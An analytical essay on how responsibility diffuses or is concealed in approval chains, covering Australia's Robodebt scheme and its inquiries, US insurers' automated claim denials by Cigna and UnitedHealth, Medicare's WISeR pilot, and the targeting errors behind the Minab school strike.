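The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry on January 10, 2017 (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023). The Ombudsman can't order a department to end a policy, but a finding that averaging was unlawful would have been very hard to ignore.

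By this time the officials had much more to lose by telling the truth than in 2015, when they would have lost a budget measure. They would now have had to explain why the government had been collecting unlawful debts for eighteen months, and who had known.

At a meeting on January 16, Social Services did not mention its 2014 legal advice. It then obtained a new opinion from one of the same lawyers, who this time approved averaging as a "last resort". The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice, it received only the new opinion. The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson had decided to withhold the 2014 advice.

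The concealment nearly failed because two departments were involved. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed, which mentioned legislative change, so the Ombudsman's staff asked Social Services about it. On March 1, Social Services sent both legal opinions and claimed that the first concerned an earlier version of the plan, which Human Services had since adjusted. That claim was false, and the department withheld the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown this.

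The Ombudsman's staff now had the 2014 advice and the signed brief, but they accepted the explanation. They also gave weight to a letter from Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, saying that the scheme met legal requirements. Pratt had given this assurance on the most important question in the inquiry without seeing the 2014 advice or taking any steps to check.

The Ombudsman's report in April criticised parts of the scheme but did not call averaging unlawful, according to The New Daily (2023). Ministers and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. Louise Macleod, who had worked on the inquiry, told the Royal Commission that she had never seen several documents from Human Services that raised doubts about legality.

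Lawyers inside Human Services also had doubts. While Campbell was on leave in January 2017, her stand-in asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. Greggery also describes a practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft. Officials could then know what their lawyers thought without having a final opinion that required them to act.

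### How claimants ended it

The people who received the debts had no part in approving the scheme, but they could appeal to a tribunal. On March 8, 2017, the tribunal ruled in one case that averaging income was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services didn't appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts, and it continued to average everyone else's income. A successful appeal could therefore leave the rule unchanged, much as in the accountability sinks Davies describes.

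In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a university student, asked the Federal Court to rule on the scheme itself. The department recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero, and the parties then argued over whether her case still had any purpose. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, brought a case that the department couldn't end by recalculating. The government sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, who advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded shortly before Amato's hearing.

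Asking him in 2015 would have taken very little effort. The NACC thought it very likely that competent independent advice before the Cabinet decision would have stopped the scheme, or at least forced a change in the law.

### The anti-corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the NACC in a sealed chapter of its report. In 2024, the NACC decided not to investigate, partly because it expected to find little new evidence. Its inspector then found that the NACC's commissioner had a conflict of interest and had not properly removed himself from that decision, which the NACC acknowledges. A former High Court judge reconsidered the matter, and deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour led a new investigation. The NACC published the results on March 11, 2026.

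| Person and position at the time | Royal Commission's main finding | NACC's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Deliberately misled Cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
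| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Failed to give legal advice that executives did not want | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Stayed silent about a misleading Cabinet proposal | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Let Cabinet be misled by failing to ask an obvious question | No corrupt conduct |

The two bodies disagreed even about Withnell. The NACC was not satisfied that he meant to mislead Cabinet, because by late February 2015 his colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

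The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It can force witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors can't use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Withnell had admitted to the NACC that he rewrote the proposal to pretend there would be no averaging, and that he always knew there would be. Wilson had admitted that she probably left out the 2014 advice. The NACC thought a jury would have reasonable doubt without these admissions.

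Bovens's definition of accountability includes both an explanation and possible consequences, and here obtaining the explanation made it harder to impose consequences. The public might never have learned what Withnell knew if there had been no power to compel answers. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* defends the rule for that reason, but expresses doubt that the two officials will face anything beyond damage to their reputations. Both had already retired. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission had found that twelve current or former officials, including Campbell, broke the public service's code of conduct, but it could penalise only those still working in the public service.

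De Somerville called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing but not surprising." Other critics focused on Morrison. Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt* (2026) contrasts the NACC's decision with the Royal Commission's view that he had a duty to detect anything misleading in his own submission. Monash Lens objects that ministers can escape responsibility just by saying nobody advised them.

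The NACC answered that a minister can't re-examine every proposal with the skill of a department's experts. Morrison's committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and he had 51 proposals in his own portfolio. Every official who testified about whether Morrison had told them to avoid legislation denied that he had.

This is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, but a less convincing defence of how Morrison did his job. He didn't need to interpret the Social Security Act to notice that lawyers wanted new legislation in February and apparently no longer wanted it in March. If the NACC is right that ministers have no time to notice such things, he had formal but not effective authority over the scheme's legality, and Cabinet approval offered the public very little protection.

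Critics also objected to the private hearings. The NACC replied that the law allows public hearings only in exceptional circumstances, and that publicity could have harmed witnesses or prejudiced a trial. No trial followed, but the NACC couldn't have known that when it began.

Its broader answer was that serious maladministration is often not corruption. It quoted Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021 and wrote that, between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up as an explanation. However, Murphy was describing the evidence he had before the Royal Commission collected its documents.

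### Diffused or concealed

Responsibility for Robodebt was both diffused and concealed, two problems that a long approval chain can hide. Responsibility is diffused when many people each know or control part of a decision and none of them does enough to stop it, as in Thompson's problem of many hands. It is concealed when someone knows what is wrong and keeps it from people who could act on it. The two look alike from outside because in both cases a series of people approve something they should have rejected.

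The scheme's approval in 2015 seems to have resulted mostly from diffused responsibility, with one act of concealment at a critical point. The compliance branch misread the law, Social Services didn't press its objection, and Morrison didn't ask about the reversal. The NACC also blamed an unrealistic timetable and pressure from Golightly. Withnell's deception mattered because Social Services was the body most likely to insist on new legislation. But the deception worked only because nobody else compared the new proposal with the brief Morrison had signed days before. Adding ten more members to Cabinet would probably not have changed the outcome.

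The scheme's survival after January 2017 owes much more to concealment. By then the objections were public, and officials had the old legal advice in their files. If the Royal Commission was right about Campbell, Halbert and Musolino, senior people in both departments took part in the concealment. The NACC's findings attribute it to only one official on each of two occasions. Even on that narrower account, Wilson misled the Ombudsman, the only outside body asking the right question, and the government kept raising debts based on averaged income for more than two years after the Ombudsman's report.

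Much of what happened falls between concealment and organisational confusion. Wilson did not ask how the scheme would work without averaging, and lawyers left opinions in draft. They had a motive for not finding out, because knowing would have obliged them to object.

To reduce diffusion of responsibility, an organisation can assign a particular question to one person who has the time and expertise to answer it. Concealment needs a different remedy, because that person may be the one hiding the answer. Withnell, for example, held the title of general manager of business integrity, and an extra reviewer who relied on his account would have learned only what he chose to reveal. Reviewers therefore need access to the original documents, and officials must have a reason to fear discovery.

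The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that departments attach to each budget proposal any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation, so that ministers can read the advice. It also recommended that departments finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't, which makes it harder to avoid knowing about legal problems. Under a third recommendation, departmental secretaries would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. By February 2026 the government had told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the rules on budget proposals and the Ombudsman were in place.

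Attaching the advice is probably the most useful of these, because it both helps a busy minister and obstructs a dishonest official. The duty to help the Ombudsman is weaker on its own, since investigators can't demand a document they don't know exists. In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff found the contradiction only because a second department happened to hold a copy of the brief. They could also have asked an independent lawyer whether the explanation they received made sense, as the government finally did when Amato took it to court.

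## Health insurers' automated denials and the doctors who sign them

The ministers who approved Robodebt relied on a document that left out the averaging. Doctors at some American health insurers have approved refusals with even less information, thousands of times a month. When an insurer refuses to pay for a test because it considers the test unnecessary, it is making a medical judgement, and many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. That doctor could overrule the software, but if she signs a bad refusal, the patient gets the bill and the doctor may never hear about it.

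### Cigna's batches

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test showed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland man with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D, as his doctor had suspected. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary". A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica and another news organisation, The Capitol Forum, found from Cigna's internal records that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

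Cigna has a claim-review system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments and the conditions for which it accepts each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list and flags any mismatch. According to former employees, medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

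The records showed that doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor.

Before PxDx, careful review protected patients in an odd way, by being expensive. A nurse screened a doubtful claim and a medical director reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill. Batch signatures removed most of that cost. Suppose a test costs $200 and a full review costs $300. Without PxDx, the insurer pays for the test even if it was pointless. With PxDx, it can refuse 100 such claims almost for free. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If those five all win, and each appeal costs $300 to handle, the saving is still

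95 × $200 − 5 × $300 = $17,500

This saving doesn't depend on whether the 95 patients who gave up had needed the test. (If an employer funds the plan, the employer may get much of the saving.)

Cigna did a calculation of this sort in 2014 for a test that detects nerve damage. In a company presentation, it estimated that adding the test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna also predicted "a negative customer experience", but still added the test.

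The medical directors had a reason to keep up the pace, because Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. It's unclear whether the scorecard affected their pay. Like the caseworker in the benefit office, they were monitored for how many decisions they made but, as far as ProPublica's account goes, not for whether those decisions were right.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had created PxDx to speed up the payment of correctly coded claims. It added that PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. In a statement quoted by Medical Economics (2023), it described PxDx as an ordinary check on codes. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", and InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of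 improperly rejecting claims* reports its position that the system doesn't run on AI.

Cigna is probably right that PxDx isn't AI, since the system as ProPublica describes it is little more than a lookup table. That matters less than it seems, because Robodebt's averaging wasn't AI either, and a simple rule can still produce refusals faster than anyone can read them.

A better defence is that a doctor has nothing to add when the rule is clear. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the work on PxDx, said the list simply let Cigna cheaply identify the claims it had a right to deny, and that manual reviews would add administrative cost to medicine. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, opening 300,000 files to confirm this would be a waste, and experts could do more good by checking the list. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, automatically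 blocks claims with the wrong codes.

But Medicare's automatic system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds, which is what Cigna's letter to van Terheyden did. Whether he needed the test depended on his symptoms. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found that it had been necessary. Cigna eventually paid.

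### The doctor who pushes the button

Six Cigna members sued in California, alleging that their plans promised decisions by a medical director but a computer made them. Cigna answered that its doctors did make the decisions, because they were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that when a plan promises a medical director's decision, an algorithm may not make it, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

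He also considered a California law that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, refuse care as medically unnecessary. He thought a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the software, so the conduct the plaintiffs described would break this law.

This ruling only decided whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and made no finding on whether Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. Judge Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna offered evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

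In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approve a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said the evidence would prove this. It also said its doctors can and do reverse denials when an appeal supplies information establishing that the service was necessary.

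By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two of the original plaintiffs remained, and their lawyers were sharing witness interviews with a similar suit in Connecticut. On October 30, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million Cigna members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the parties' proposed schedule, arguments over that request will run into March 2027, five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

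### nH Predict and the length of a stay

PxDx handles small bills that arrive after treatment. nH Predict, another disputed tool, concerns patients who are still in a nursing facility and may have to leave if the insurer stops paying.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. These details of the lead case come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. Lokken was in Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide Medicare benefits under contract with the government. The government mostly pays them a fixed amount per member, so they generally gain when they spend less on care.

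UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how many days he will need in the facility. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose a date for reviewing his case. The company says that at the review she collects the facility's records, then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director.

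Only a medical director, not the coordinator, can refuse coverage. UnitedHealth Group says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth, and new medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training.

The families suing allege that the tool made the decisions in place of doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* quotes their complaint, which calls the tool's predictions "rigid and unrealistic". It also mentions an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that employees were pressured to use the tool to cut costs. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the estimated days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.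 No court has made findings about this target.

If the target existed as described, the families and the company could both be partly right. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across many patients. A coordinator could try to meet it without denying anything herself, by scheduling a review for the day the estimate runs out and referring the case to the medical director then. He might never see the estimate, but it would have determined when she asked him to consider ending the stay. He could still approve more days if he had the time and the records to see why the patient needed them.

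The estimate also has a harmless use. A coordinator who expects a patient to go home in two weeks can arrange home care and order safety devices in time. Whether use of the estimate helps or harms the patient depends on what happens to the coordinator if the patient stays longer than predicted.

### The documents UnitedHealth must produce

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The court may never decide whether Lokken should have had more than 19 days.

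The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then granted much of the families' request for evidence. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions. It must also produce records since November 2017 of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this type of care. The order requires UnitedHealth to name the members of its internal AI Review Board and produce their documents on nH Predict. UnitedHealth must also disclose what it expected to save on such care when it bought naviHealth.

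The magistrate judge refused to order production of the tool's source code and data, the company's overall finances, or internal investigations into its use of other algorithms. She did not rule on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, because that question is still to be decided in the case.

The personnel records are probably more useful than the code for finding out who had effective authority. The code might show how the tool arrived at a number of days, but not what happened to a coordinator who asked for another week. The AI Review Board is in roughly the same position as the benefit office's committee. Its papers could be just as useful as the personnel records, because they may show whether any member asked how often patients won their appeals.

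The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the software's estimates contributed to the rise, but naviHealth introduced its own staff and procedures at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to the estimates.

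A judge gave UnitedHealth until April 29, 2026 to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* (2026). In August the two sides were still fighting over procedure. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families objected that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline for doing so.

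### What successful appeals can tell us

The most quoted number in the Lokken case, the complaint's "90% error rate", is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the rate gives little evidence of how often the unchallenged denials were wrong.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published better figures in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In June 2024, the 19 organisations reviewed denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of the appeals.

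Out of 1,000 requests, the insurers refused 120. Patients appealed about 22 of the refusals and won about 21, while about 98 went unchallenged. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some people care they needed, and said the result raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

The share of those that were wrong may be lower than 95%. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, and some win by sending records that the first reviewer never saw, so the first refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence available. But many people with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or have no family to help. Very different error rates would produce the same appeal figures, as this table shows for 100 denials, assuming that every appeal reaches the right answer.

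| | If 40 of the 100 denials were wrong | If 90 were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong denials that patients appeal | 43% | 19% |
| Share of correct denials that patients appeal | 1.5% | 9% |
| Appeals | 18 | 18 |
| Appeals won | 17 | 17 |

Without knowing who appeals, one can only say that at least 17% of the denials were wrong and at least 1% were right. Politicians have drawn broader conclusions anyway. In a 2023 letter quoted by ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that about 80% of one group of Cigna's denials ended in reversal, and warned that if PxDx was similar, policyholders were paying for care their insurance should cover. That similarity is uncertain because PxDx bills are small and few people contest them.

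Independent doctors could measure the error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials, including the ones nobody appealed. The inspector general did this in an earlier report, from 2022, and found that 13% of a sample of denied requests in Medicare Advantage had met Medicare's coverage rules. That sample covered many kinds of care in 2019, so the figure may not apply to nursing facilities. But it suggests that the error rate can differ widely from the success rate of appeals.

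naviHealth did worse than the others. It handled half of all the requests in the 2026 review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Patients who appealed naviHealth's denials won 97% of the time. In response, UnitedHealth said that its algorithm doesn't dictate how long patients can stay and that it uses the tool appropriately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026).

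The 97% that people have treated as a verdict on nH Predict concerns whether patients could enter a facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about how long they could stay. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. If so, the 97% is evidence against naviHealth's reviewers and procedures and doesn't measure the tool's performance.

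Judging by these figures, a wrong denial also costs an insurer little. If the insurer loses an appeal, it pays for care it should have covered anyway, plus the cost of handling the appeal. If nobody appeals, it keeps the money. HHS OIG recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare fix whatever is going wrong in the initial reviews. The agency did not explicitly say whether it agreed.

### A pilot that pays for refusals

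The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is testing an arrangement in which the reviewing company loses its fee if its refusal is reversed. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely made patients get approval before treatment. Since January 1, 2026, a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has introduced these reviews for certain services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that CMS chose one technology company for each state to review requests with AI and similar tools. The services include skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal, steroid injections for back pain, and implants that stimulate nerves.

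Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company earns a share of the spending that each valid refusal avoids, and nothing for an approval. This is uncomfortably close to the arrangement in *Tumey v. Ohio*, where a village mayor collected his costs only when he convicted. CMS has added safeguards that the village lacked. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS withholds or takes back the fee if the patient or provider wins an appeal.

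The inspector general's figures give a rough idea of how much the second safeguard is worth. Suppose that patients appeal 18% of wrong refusals and win 95% of those appeals. The chance that a wrong refusal costs the company its fee is then

0.18 × 0.95 = 17.1%

If the company earns $100 for a correct refusal, it earns about $83 on average for a wrong one and nothing for approving the request. To make wrong refusals unprofitable by this route alone, CMS would have to charge the company a penalty on top of the lost fee. A wrong refusal loses money only if r·P > (1 − r)·F, where r is the chance of reversal, P is the penalty and F is the fee, so the penalty would have to be almost five times the fee.

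These rates come from a different part of Medicare and cover all denials, right or wrong. If wrongly denied patients appealed 43% of the time, as in the first column of the table above, the penalty would need to be only about one and a third times the fee.

Other rules have a larger effect on what the company earns from refusals. A doctor whose request the company refuses can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for every extra review and loses its fee if the resubmission succeeds. It also earns at most one fee per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses.

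Suppose an extra review costs the company $40, doctors resubmit half of the wrongly refused requests once and succeed, and patients successfully appeal 17.1% of the rest. The company then keeps its fee in about 41% of cases and spends an average of $20 per wrong refusal on extra reviews, so a wrong refusal is now worth only about $21. If doctors resubmit more than about two thirds of these requests, the company loses money on wrong refusals. The $40 is invented, but the example shows that the safeguard depends on how persistent doctors are. The safeguard also requires unpaid work from doctors, which a large hospital can take on more easily than a small practice.

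Audits could have an even larger effect. CMS regularly checks the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and can reduce their payments for inaccuracy or delay. A company that earns $100 on each of 1,000 correct refusals might add 50 wrong ones, which would bring in about $1,100 on the assumptions above. If an audit then cut all its fees by 5%, it would lose about $5,000. CMS can also demand a correction plan or remove the company from the pilot. These penalties work only if auditors find the wrong refusals, so they need to sample refusals that nobody appealed.

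There is a reasonable case for giving someone an interest in denying treatment, because the doctors and suppliers who request it are usually paid more for providing more, and traditional Medicare has had few ways to challenge their requests. KFF reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and that investigators found several instances of fraud.

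But most of that growth came from rising prices, which prior approval does not lower. CMS separately cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide in January 2026, and expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. Spending on the other WISeR services had been roughly flat. Most of the patients the pilot affects will be seeking treatment for joint or back pain, where waste on that scale is less evident.

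Evidence from the pilot's first year is thin. KFF mentions that hospitals and doctors complained in the first month about poor communication and paperwork. In March the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot's safeguards and performance, alleging that AI-driven review had produced inappropriately high denial rates. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports the suit and CMS's position that licensed clinicians decide every refusal. Neither a high denial rate nor a clinician's signature would establish whether the refusals were appropriate. The best evidence would be audit results, if CMS published how many unappealed refusals its auditors had checked and how many of those were wrong.

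The fee also goes to the company, not necessarily to the clinician who signs. CMS can take money back from the company for a bad refusal, but if the company rates its clinicians on speed, those clinicians will be in much the same position as Cigna's medical directors.

### Laws that require a doctor's decision

State legislators have mostly responded by requiring a doctor to review denials. California, which already had the law that Judge Drozd applied to the PxDx allegations, added another that took effect in January 2025. The new law forbids software to deny care on grounds of medical necessity and requires the human reviewer to consider the patient's own clinical history. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and use independent medical judgement. Mondaq also cites a 2024 federal rule that insurers should not use AI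 as the sole basis for a denial.

A law that only says who must decide would change little at Cigna, where doctors were already signing the denials. Maryland requires company doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case. When ProPublica asked the state's insurance regulator about Cigna's practice, the regulator replied that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply, but did not say that any had broken the law.

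If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes reviewing each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100. That is about two months of full-time work for 70 doctors. At an assumed $150 an hour, each review would have cost $12.50, much less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each refused nerve test. So the doctors' time alone would probably not have made the system unaffordable.

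A doctor who spends five minutes looking at only two codes and a coverage policy will usually agree with the software, because the reason for ordering the test is in the patient's file. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information about the patient. Getting and reading the file is the expensive part of a review, so the most important laws are those that require it. California's newer law does so by requiring attention to the patient's history. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is harder to enforce, because a doctor can certify that she used her judgement as quickly as she can sign a denial.

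These requirements cost money, and patients pay for some of it through premiums. Judge Drozd acknowledged this when he wrote that Californians can no longer accept medical decisions by anyone other than a licensed professional in exchange for a lower premium. Some people might have liked that deal for cheap tests, but they would have had trouble judging it because customers can't look up an insurer's error rate on denials.

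State laws also leave out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. The Lokken families lost their state-law claims because Medicare's rules took priority, which left them arguing about what their plan documents had promised.

Where they apply, the laws give patients grounds to sue. The phrase "licensed physician" in California's older law helped the case against Cigna survive, because a judge could consider whether a doctor had really made the decision. But lawsuits are slow, and this one began only after journalists obtained a company spreadsheet. To detect an average review time of 1.2 seconds without a leak, regulators could ask insurers for the same records every quarter, including how many denials each doctor signed, how long the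 doctor spent on them and whether the doctor opened the files.

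## The Minab school strike: a targeting process with many reviewers

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. One of the files held by the people who reviewed targets for the US military before the war wrongly described the school as a military site. A Cigna doctor could at least learn why a test had been ordered by opening the patient's file, but a target reviewer who opened this file would have found false information.

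### The strike and the evidence about it

The US military has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The fullest account of the inquiry is Bloomberg's, which appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the inquiry and to more than two dozen other people, all unnamed. The officials said they could share only some of what they knew, and nobody outside the government can check their account against the inquiry's report.

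A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The investigators concluded that missiles hit the school twice within a short time, and that the second strike hit the upper floor, where children had moved. They also found that the school building was the intended point of impact. The mistake was therefore in what people believed about the building rather than in the missiles' accuracy.

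Counts of the dead differ. In March the mission's chair put the number at more than 168 (UN News, 2026), while *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian officials were still using 168 in November.

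### From an old record to a launch

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Military Times reported that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

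One US intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Before the war, the site went into the Maven Smart System with this old label. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staff choose targets and plan attacks. The Minab site was among the recommended targets for the first day. It then went through further stages of the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps between gathering intelligence and firing a weapon.

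Nobody has published what each reviewer saw, but the usual duties of each job suggest what they could have caught.

| Stage | What it could have caught | What officials or news reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | That the record was out of date | One noticed the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the main database |
| Imagery specialists | The walls, entrances and soccer pitch | Targeting officials reportedly used old images |
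| Targeteers, who develop targets and match them to weapons | That the building stood outside the base's wall and had a website | Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes |
| Civilian-harm specialists | That children would be there on a school day | Nobody consulted them |
| Lawyers | That the file had no recent proof of military use | Confidence in the military label stayed high |
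| Commanders | The same lack of proof, and they could have delayed the strike | Confidence stayed high, with more than 1,000 targets to hit in a day |
| Launch crews | Probably nothing, since they work from the coordinates they receive | The missiles hit the building the US had aimed at |

The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that confidence stayed high at every stage. This suggests that each approval reassured the next reviewer without adding evidence, since all the reviewers relied on the same record.

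NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times article from June, which reported that targeting staff had relied on seven-year-old satellite pictures in which the school did not appear. Those pictures would date from about 2019, by which time the walls and the soccer pitch were visible in commercial images. Either the pictures were older or less clear than reported, or someone looked at evidence of a school and didn't recognise it. Newer pictures would solve the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

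The civilian-harm specialists might have been the most useful reviewers, because they map who lives and works around a target and so have a reason to look beyond the military's own record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and the one at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, went from ten people to one. The officials said that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review wasn't mandatory, though it had become routine.

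If searching for a site's name online and looking at a recent image takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which is one long day for ten people or more than ten working days for one. The search would miss places with no online presence, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a fuller review would have raised doubts about Minab. Staffing was also not the only obstacle. According to the officials, the military had decided not to involve the team in planning. Adding specialists would not have caught more errors unless the military consulted them.

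### A check that each side could leave to the other

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to the officials. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

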